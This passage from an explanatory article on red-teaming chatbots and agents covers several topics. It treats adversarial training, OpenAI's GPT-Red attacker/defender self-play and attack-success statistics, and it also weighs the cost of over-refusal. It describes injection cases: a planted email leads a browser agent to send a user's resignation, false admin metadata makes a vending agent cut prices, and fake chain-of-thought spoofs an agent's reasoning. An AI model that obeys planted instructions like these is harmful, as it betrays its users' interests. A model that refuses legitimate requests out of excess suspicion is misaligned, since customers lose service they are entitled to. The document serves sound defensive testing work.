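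The shop can therefore use the method but not the rankings. It could write at least one message for each of the 34 techniques, send each message enough times to detect a modest weakness, and record the attempts and successes for each technique. At 59 attempts per technique, one goal takes 2,006 attempts, or about five and a half hours if each takes ten seconds. If the chatbot later gains access to reviews and the order system, the team should repeat the tests with the messages hidden in reviews, because a technique that failed in the chat window may work there.

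## What happens when the inputs found are used to train the model?

A developer that can change a model's weights can use successful attacks as training examples to teach the model to resist them, which is called adversarial training. Most shops rent a model and leave this work to its developer, but a shop that runs its own copy of an open-weight model could do it too.

### The training loop and its effect on testing

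For the shop, one round would have four steps.

1. The team collects the inputs that worked, such as the message from a supposed employee that obtained MAPLE20.
2. It pairs each input with the behaviour it wants. In supervised fine-tuning, someone writes the reply that the chatbot should have given, perhaps one that keeps the code private and offers to check whether the customer's order was late. In reinforcement learning, a judge rewards the chatbot's own good replies instead.
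3. It trains the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests so that the model keeps its normal skills.
4. It attacks the new version and takes whatever still works back to step 1.

Training passes a judging error in step 2 on to the model. OpenAI describes a training task whose system prompt bans Unicode symbols and pictograms. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A model trained on that verdict could learn to turn away customers who write in Chinese.

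After step 3, the collected attacks are no longer an independent test. If the staff message now fails, the model may have learned to resist claims of authority, or it may have learned to recognize that one message. Rerunning the message can't show which. The same problem arises without any training if the team keeps editing the system prompt until every stored attack fails. The old attacks are still useful as regression tests.

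An independent test needs attacks that the team kept out of training. Holding out a random tenth of the messages gives a weak test, because near-copies of them stay in the training set. The team learns more by holding out a whole technique or type of task, and more still by using an attacker that played no part in the training.

### Hardening a browser agent

OpenAI used this loop in 2025 for the agent in its Atlas browser. It trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning. Before submitting an injection, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which returned all the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced, and could revise the draft several times. OpenAI's attacker had an advantage over real ones because OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders.

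One attack it found was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. A company that rents its model could do the same. The announcement describes the method but gives no success rates from before and after the training, so the benefit is hard to judge. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

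### GPT-Red: training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. It learns by self-play against several defenders, the models it attacks. One round goes like this:

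1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place where untrusted text enters, such as one search result, email or file. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, for example to make the defender send private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It then submits one final version.
3. Programs and language models check that version. If it changes something that a real attacker could not control, GPT-Red's reward is zero.
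4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

The defender can't earn the full reward by refusing everything, because it has to finish the task. Jailbreaks need a different reward because refusal is often the right answer. For these, a judge measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is rewarded for bringing the reply closer to that answer, and the defender for keeping it further away. OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation or similar, because the reply would give the user no new information.

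In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of strategies, as attackers also do when training rewards only success. To fix this, OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. When it trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. OpenAI says that GPT-Red varies its attacks even within one scenario, but it bases this on people reading the attacks and does not report technique coverage.

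The attacks also became more elaborate as training went on. Early ones told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones included "fake chain-of-thought", in which the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. In PIAtlas, this would probably count as structural spoofing.

### What was new in each test?

OpenAI's results answer different questions, depending on what the attacker or the target had met before.

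| Result | Target | Familiar from training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios, people 13% | GPT-5.1 | Possibly the target | Scenarios and goals |
| GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals | A live vending-machine agent | General attack skills | The whole application |
| 0.05% of direct injections worked | GPT-5.6 Sol | The attacker | Environments |
| Under 4% of indirect injections worked | GPT-5.6 | The attacker | Scenarios |
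| 4.1% of fake chain-of-thought attacks worked, down from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 | The type of attack | Little |
| 11% to just under 50% of held-out attacks worked | GPT-5.6 | The attacker | The strongest attacks, whole datasets, or all coding tasks |
| No attack by human contestants worked | GPT-5.6 | Possibly some techniques | The attackers |

The first two rows measure GPT-Red's skill, and the others measure GPT-5.6's resistance.

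The comparison with people used scenarios from a 2025 contest in indirect prompt injection. OpenAI removed the contestants' injections and had GPT-Red write its own. Part of GPT-Red's large lead comes from being able to practise on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the contestants when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could query the target. The result shows that GPT-Red is very good at writing injections that work in a given scenario. That is only part of a human tester's job, and OpenAI cautions that people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

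The vending machine stood in OpenAI's office, where an agent built by Andon Labs set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers on Slack. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then used false metadata marking its message as an administrator's to get the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is one system, and the shop's anonymous customer would have no such simulation. But the trick resembles a false claim to be staff, and the agent's job was much like that of a shop's chatbot with access to orders.

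Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test in held-out environments, so the model had not simply memorized those cases. But GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks used to train the model, so a different attacker using other methods might succeed more often.

Attacks held out of training are a harder test. OpenAI sorted sets of GPT-Red's attacks by their average success, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each domain and the entire domain of agentic coding. The model resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every test and 89% in the best. Even in the best test, the measured failure rate of 11% is far above one in 2,000, though OpenAI says some of the remaining failures are grading errors.

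The human contestants had no role in the training, but they wrote their texts before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt to it.

Comparing model generations doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. Earlier versions of GPT-Red also helped train the models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI's two accounts differ). Smaller experiments give clearer evidence. In one, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against either of two fixed attackers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-Mini before and after training with newly generated attacks. The model's average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks, some of which used attacks by people or attacks unlike the training data.

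### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI has reported further gains since July. In September, it described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model). According to the Chinese journalist 鲍's summary of the card in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Luna, the model for free accounts, resisted 99.79% and 95.80%.

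These tests again used the GPT-Red method, so they have the same weakness as the 0.05% figure. They do show that indirect injection is still the larger problem, since Sol failed on 2.87% of indirect injections and 0.01% of direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction for GPT-5.6. For the shop, letting the chatbot read product reviews would probably add more risk than the chat window already poses. Luna, the other GPT-6 model, failed on about 21 times as many direct injections as Sol, so a shop that chooses a smaller model to save money may get less protection.

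### Does training on a narrow set of attacks transfer?

If a team trains a model on whatever its generator finds, and the generator keeps finding the same trick, the model may learn to resist only that trick. The most cited evidence comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ASPIRE. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on fixed attacks plus new ones from RL-Hammer, an attacker rewarded only for success. The new attacks clustered around two templates. On InjecAgent, a family of attacks not seen in training, the attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

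The experiment's other results are more mixed. In the table, "reasoning" means that the model also learned to check whether each action follows from the user's request before taking it.

| Measure | Before training | After training | After training with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of unseen fixed attacks, on average | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Success of an adaptive attacker | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
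| User tasks completed under attack | 44.5% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

He and colleagues conclude that the training failed to improve robustness to held-out strategies, but their own average fell by 13.7 points. Training on the narrow set helped against most unseen attacks and apparently hurt against one family. The five-point rise in that family, on one small model, is a reason to test each family separately but only weak evidence that narrow training usually backfires.

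They then tried to make the attacks more varied. A language model described the strategy behind each attack, and a program built a dictionary of recurring strategies from these descriptions. The attacker earned extra reward for successful attacks that the dictionary explained poorly. The researchers trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each of five phases and tested it on ChatInject, another unseen attack family. Without the extra reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% to 25% over the five phases. With it, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. The trends suggest that variety helps, but the run with the extra reward started with a much higher success rate, and the two runs finished only five points apart.

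The full system, which combines varied attacks, reasoning and reinforcement learning, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10% on both models tested. The researchers changed several things at once, so this result does not show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studied variety more directly, for jailbreaks. The researchers broke known attacks down into reusable skills and found that combinations of a few earlier skills can explain most of what a new attack does. An attack written as a short story in French, for example, might be new as a whole but combine two familiar skills. They therefore trained models on many combinations of skills, which made the models substantially more robust to unseen attacks. According to Dabas and colleagues, covering more skills is key, and more data alone is not enough.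 Damianakis and Psounis add that the benefit appeared even when the number of training examples stayed the same, so this is stronger evidence for variety than the InjecAgent result, although training on jailbreak skills may not help against injections.

Large developers have reached similar conclusions, according to Damianakis and Psounis' account of their reports. Google DeepMind trains Gemini on a broad range of attacks because a model trained on hand-written ones may not resist others. It rewards its automated attacker for new kinds of manipulation rather than new wording. Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 had learned to recognize injections in tool results but had become more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. In the shop, such a model might ignore an instruction in a product review but follow the same one in a courier's email that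 a customer pastes into the chat. A team that trains on one delivery route should therefore retest the others, including those that were safe before.

### The cost to legitimate users

The easiest way for a model to resist attacks is to refuse more often. Guo and colleagues list over-refusal among the shortcuts models learn in this kind of training. The shop's chatbot might stop leaking MAPLE20 but also stop applying it to late orders, or it might turn away anyone who mentions a discount.

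Even a small increase in refusals of legitimate requests can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, of which 10 are attacks, and training cuts the success rate of an attack from 5% to 1%. This prevents 0.4 leaks a month on average. If the chatbot also refuses one more legitimate request in every hundred, it turns away about 100 customers a month. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak does.

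Testers check for this side effect by rerunning ordinary tasks without an attack, measuring how often the model completes the user's task during an attack, and sending harmless requests that resemble attacks. For the last test, the shop could write messages from real employees whose own orders are late, or from customers who ask what a discount code is. The team should hold these requests out of training too, for the same reason it holds out attacks.

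In the experiment by He and colleagues, the model completed considerably fewer ordinary tasks after training, 48 of 97 (49.5%) instead of 60 (61.9%). When trained with reasoning, it completed 53. The measure does not separate refusals from mistakes, so some of the loss may come from a small model getting worse at the tasks rather than refusing more of them.

OpenAI reports a much better outcome. It tested GPT-5.6 on general capabilities and on tasks designed to expose over-refusal, and says normal capabilities were unaffected. But it published no figures for the over-refusal tests, so outsiders can't tell whether "unaffected" means no change or a small one. For GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues report minimal loss of capability and more helpful replies in general safety tests, while unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

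Excessive suspicion can take forms other than refusal. 鲍 relates that OpenAI found its GPT-6 models sometimes mistook obstacles in its alignment tests for prompt injections. OpenAI does not attribute this to adversarial training. A shop's chatbot that made the same mistake might treat a genuine notice that the order system is down as an attack and ignore it.

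## What can test results show about a model's robustness?

After a test, the shop's team has either messages that obtained MAPLE20 or a log in which every attempt failed. A single success proves that the chatbot can fail, but even thousands of failed attempts don't rule out a message that works.

### What a success proves

If one message gets the chatbot to reveal the code, and a person has checked that the judge was right, the team knows that an attacker with the access described in its threat model can cause this failure. The finding holds even if the chatbot later refuses the same message, because a message that works once in 100 tries is still useful to a customer willing to try 100 times.

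The success is weak evidence of how often the failure will happen in practice. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft explain that testers who have found a harmful reply may not know how likely the same prompt is to cause it again, or why it worked. The shop's team can measure the message's reliability by sending it another 100 times. It also needs to know how many customers attack the chatbot, since

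expected leaks per month = attacks per month × success rate of those attacks.

At best, a test measures the second number, and only for attacks like the ones the team sent. The first number has to come from the chatbot's logs.

Test conditions can also favour the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through text the models would read. The contestants could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Few real attackers know that much. The researchers therefore call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of real-world frequency. "Upper bound" is too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same information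 could do better. Damianakis and Psounis more cautiously write that AutoPI's results don't limit what other kinds of attacker can achieve.

The harm a fault causes depends on how the model is used and what systems it is connected to. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarizing patient records, where a fault could do far more damage. If the shop's order system accepts MAPLE20 on any order, somebody could post the code on a coupon site and the shop would lose money until it noticed, but the leaked code is almost worthless if the system checks that the parcel was late.

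### What zero successes prove

Now suppose that all 3,000 attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the team sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With *n* = 3,000, the upper bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a run of this length would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

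At a rate of 0.1%, a million similar attempts would produce about 1,000 successes, and a customer who sent 1,000 such messages would have a 63% chance of getting the code at least once. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the team would need 30,000 attempts to lower the bound to 0.01%.

The 0.1% bound assumes that the 3,000 attempts are independent. If the team sent 60 different messages 50 times each, it learned a lot about those 60 and much less about the next message its generator will write. In the extreme case, where a message either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing and the bound is about 3/60, or 5%. The bound for the discount code alone is also about 5% if the team divides the 3,000 attempts evenly among 50 goals, because each goal gets only 60. If the judge misses one leak in ten, the 0.1% bound rises to 0.11%.

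Even if the attempts are perfectly independent, the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same generator. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that message *x* obtains the code. The 3,000 attempts put a bound on the average of *q*(*x*) over the generator's messages, weighted by how often it writes each one. An attacker who adapts looks for the message with the highest *q*(*x*), which can be high even when the average is low. For example, a generator might be able to write a million equally likely messages, of which one always works and the others never do. A run of 3,000 random messages would miss the working one 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who found it would succeed every time. If near misses drew partial answers from the chatbot, the attacker could use them as clues and find the working message much sooner than by guessing. The attacker may also use a kind of technique that the generator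 never tries.

A team can calculate a similar bound for an adaptive attacker, but it has to count complete searches instead of single messages. Suppose an attack program gets 500 attempts per search, and 30 independent searches all fail. The chance that another such search succeeds then has an upper bound of about 3/30, or 10%. This bound is loose despite the 15,000 attempts, and it applies only to the same program with the same attempt limit.

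### How much depends on the attack

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues used their tool OpenRT to attack 20 models with the same set of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and only full compliance counted as a success. The success rates show how much the results of two tests of one model can differ, but they don't describe current chatbots, because newer versions have since replaced all the models.

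| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedQueen (a conversation that conceals its purpose) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Mousetrap (a request hidden in nested logic) | 97.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| MML (a request encoded across image and text) | 4.5% | 75.0% | 58.0% |
| X-Teaming (cooperating agents that plan the conversation) | 75.5% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| EvoSynth (attack programs that evolve) | 99.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

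A team testing Grok 4.1 Fast would have reported an attack success rate of 1.5% using only RedQueen and 90.5% using only X-Teaming. The choice of attack can also change which model looks safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks much safer than GPT-5.2 under Mousetrap but much less safe under MML.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show the limits of the 3/*n* rule. The model had the lowest average attack success rate of the 20 tested, 13.4%, and 11 of the 35 attacks never succeeded against it. All the published rates are multiples of half a percent, which suggests 200 requests per attack, or about 2,200 failures across those 11 attacks. The rule then gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the success rate. That bound may well hold for more requests using the same 11 attacks, but it doesn't apply to MML or EvoSynth, which succeeded about three times in four.

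Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have patched models against particular attacks instead of making them resistant in general. This may be partly true, but the attacks also differ in strength. RedQueen succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against nine of the ten models that accept images, so its low score against Grok reflects the attack's weakness as much as Grok's resistance.

Static and adaptive tests can disagree in the same way. For a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) first tested targets with a fixed library of 279 prompts, then ran an evolutionary search that started from ten stored jailbreaks. After each generation of up to 20 messages, the search kept the highest-scoring ones and used GPT-4o to rewrite them to improve their weakest scores. According to the thesis,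 the search succeeded within three to five generations against targets that had resisted the whole library.

The published scores support this less firmly than the claim suggests. They cover one search on each of three targets, all built by the researcher, and the searches succeeded in generations 3, 5 and 4. Some prompts from the library had already worked at least partly against the most heavily protected target, a chatbot with extra security instructions. The thesis reports their share as 13.6%, which is too low because it counts all 279 prompts, including 82 written for a different kind of target. Of the 197 that received a verdict, 38 worked at least partly, or 19%. These 38 included two of the ten jailbreaks from which the search later started, so the search began with some prompts that had already had an effect.

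The search also defined success generously. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1 by checking for refusal phrases, suspicious patterns such as passwords, and length, among other things, and a score of 0.85 counted as a breakthrough. A reply could reach 0.90 without matching any of the patterns the tester had set for that target. The thesis makes it plausible that a short adaptive search finds what a fixed list misses, but doesn't establish how often this happens.

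*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Its adaptive attacks broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

A low success rate against several adaptive attackers is much stronger evidence of robustness than resisting every attack on a fixed list. However, adaptation doesn't always expose many more failures. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's full search succeeded in only two more scenarios than its fixed seed.

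Bullwinkel and colleagues write that, since no system is completely secure, defenders should try to make an attack cost more than it brings in. If each attempt costs one cent and the code takes 5,000 attempts on average, an attacker pays about $50 for it. That would deter somebody who wants $10 off a single order, but not somebody who plans to share the code with thousands of people. For this calculation, reporting how many attempts each success took is more useful than reporting only a percentage.

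### What static suites are good for

Fixed lists are still useful. The shop could store 200 known attacks and send each one 20 times after every update. With 25 parallel workers and ten seconds per attempt, this would take less than half an hour. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the results probably comes from the chatbot, provided the judge and settings haven't changed either. Jannawar recommends running such a suite before release whenever the model, the system prompt or the documents the chatbot searches change.

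Tests need to be repeated because attacks that worked before do not work reliably. Dziemian and colleagues re-sent 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, and many failed even on the model they had originally worked against.

A shared suite also makes models easy to compare. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, failed on 16% of the saved attacks, compared with 45% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap comes from how the attacks were selected, because the collection includes some that contestants had already used successfully on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none chosen for succeeding against Gemini 3 Pro.

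More generally, a suite's results depend on which models its attacks were collected from. Depending on the model, 44% to 81% of the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, also worked on the other models. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A shop that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones may therefore see a perfect score whatever the model's real weaknesses are.

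A static suite still works well as a minimum standard, and passing it is a reason to begin harder tests. A chatbot that gives away MAPLE20 in reply to a trick that has been public for two years isn't ready for customers.

### What people add

Programs can run those harder tests too. GPT-Red outperformed human contestants at writing injections for scenarios somebody had already set up. People are more useful for deciding what to test.

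By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In one operation, the testers combined several weaknesses. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions, then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A generator that only sends messages and searches the replies for a secret would not have produced that sequence.

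Some failures involve no attacker. Microsoft's testers played a person in distress in long conversations with a chatbot, and they worked with psychologists on guidelines for what counts as a dangerous reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found language-model judges unreliable in specialized fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they needed experts to assess the replies. In the shop example, an employee who knows the returns policy might notice that the chatbot invents refund rights, which a search for MAPLE20 would never reveal. These lessons come from Microsoft's experience, not from a controlled comparison of people with programs, but the examples show kinds of failure that the usual automated setup doesn't test for.

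Public contests bring in many people with different habits. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. The most relevant results for the shop are those on breaches of confidentiality, where direct attacks succeeded in 7.8% of sessions and indirect attacks in 29.8%.

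In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants still achieved 13 of the 37 goals at least once. Across all the models, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successful attacks.

A contest's success rate depends on who takes part, and a few people can determine the outcome. The most widely effective group of near-identical attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. This group of 63 attacks, all written by one participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, all nine models might have looked safer. The success rate is also an average that includes beginners' attempts.

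Gray Swan, the company that runs these contests, told Kahn that skilled contestants in 2024 could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have since made their models substantially more robust, and the targets are now mostly agents, which take more technical skill to attack, so fewer people are able and willing to take part. Gray Swan's latest contest, which released new scenarios each week until 2 November 2026, required contestants to direct any AI agent they used. Such a contest may increasingly measure people working with AI tools, so its results are hard to compare with those from 2024.

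### A bare model and a deployed chatbot

The same model can receive very different scores depending on what the team builds around it. In Jannawar's tests, 18 of 25 direct injections worked at least partly on a chatbot with basic safety instructions. When the system prompt also included instructions for resisting injections, only 8 of the same 25 messages worked at least partly on the same model.

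Other parts of a deployed chatbot can strengthen or weaken its defenses. A filter on the shop's replies could block any text that contains MAPLE20, which would stop a plain leak but not a disguised one. Memory could let an attacker plant an instruction in one conversation that takes effect in the next, and a test that opens a fresh chat for every message would miss this. Tools give attackers more ways in and increase the damage they could do. Some weaknesses are outside the model. Microsoft's testers used a manipulated video file to attack an application through an outdated video-processing program, a flaw that prompts sent to the model alone could not have exposed.

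Protective measures outside the model can also distort the results. If the shop's website blocks a visitor after 20 suspicious messages, the remaining 2,980 attempts never reach the model. The log should record them as blocked, because counting them as refusals would make the model look far more robust than the evidence supports. The block is still a real defence, so the team may want to report both the model's resistance and the number of attempts an attacker gets before being blocked.

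Developers test at several stages for this reason. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes four versions that testers may receive: an early model without safety measures, a model with some of them, a nearly finished system, or the product that customers use. Tests of the early model show what could happen if the other protections failed, but some findings become obsolete before release. Only the finished product includes all the protections, such as systems that detect and ban abusive users, but by then customers are already exposed to its faults.

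Published figures often describe a model at an earlier stage than readers assume, before all the safeguards are added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. An attack that worked in those tests might fail on the real product. A shop that connects the model to its own reviews and orders would also add risks that Anthropic didn't test. The shop therefore has to test its own chatbot and can't just copy a figure from a system card into its security report. Ideally, it would test first without the filters and then with them, to see how much the model and the filters each contribute.

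### Harmless requests as controls

A chatbot can also get a clean result on attacks because it refuses too much or is offline. Every test therefore needs to include harmless requests, like those used to detect over-refusal after adversarial training. If the chatbot refuses none of 300 such requests, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on its refusal rate for similar requests. If it refuses 40, it is rejecting about 13% of the harmless requests, which makes it much less useful despite its clean result on attacks.

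In Anthropic's report, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often in the same agent tests. Readers need both numbers, because either one alone would make it look like simply the most useful model or the least safe. For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms from its filters, so the filters currently interfere with some legitimate use.

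Another control checks whether the target is capable of the forbidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read Base64. Base64 attacks then fail for that reason, and the shop could lose this accidental protection when it upgrades to a better model. For agents, Damianakis and Psounis gave the target each attacker's task directly, as if the user had asked for it, and repeated this 50 times. If the agent never completed the task, a failed injection of that task is not evidence of resistance. The shop could ask its chatbot to decode a harmless Base64 message before counting failed Base64 attacks as a strength.

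### What a report has to state

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which versions they tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples. Somebody checking a claim about robustness needs more than that. The table lists the details the shop's report would have to include.

| Detail | In the shop's report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
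| Target | Model version, date, system prompt, filters, memory and tools | Readers apply a bare model's score to the whole chatbot |
| Threat model | An anonymous customer who can open unlimited chats | Readers can't tell whether the attacker had unrealistic help |
| Goals | Reveal MAPLE20 in any readable form | A partial leak counts in one test and not in another |
| Inputs | Sources, techniques, generator version, and any use in training or repairs | Attacks the chatbot already knows pass for new ones |
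| Attempts | Different messages, repeats, limit per search, blocked and crashed attempts | A few messages sent many times look like a broad test |
| Judge | Method, version, and error rates on a sample checked by people | False alarms and missed leaks stay hidden |
| Results | Successes and totals for each goal and technique, with upper bounds | An average conceals one rule that always fails |
| Controls | Harmless requests sent and refused, and checks of ability | A chatbot that refuses everything looks secure |
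| Testers | Their experience and their ties to the seller | Readers can't judge the testers' skill or independence |

One contest can yield several success rates, depending on the denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. Its headline rate is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session, and a session can contain several attempts. Both figures are correct, but readers who don't know the denominator could confuse them.

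With these details, the shop could make a claim that an outsider can check. It might report that on 3 November 2026 its team sent 3,000 different messages to the complete chatbot, each once in a new chat, and that none obtained the code. It might also report that the generator used nine named techniques and did not adapt to the replies, and that the chatbot answered 297 of 300 legitimate requests. The upper bound of 0.1% would apply to further messages from that generator to that version of the chatbot.

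An outsider who wants to repeat the test also needs the messages, but publishing the successful ones would help attackers. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on an open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States received the full collection. Jannawar warns that anyone who steals a log of successful attacks has a ready-made guide, and recommends encrypting the log and restricting access to it. The shop could likewise publish its method and counts but show the messages only to an independent tester.
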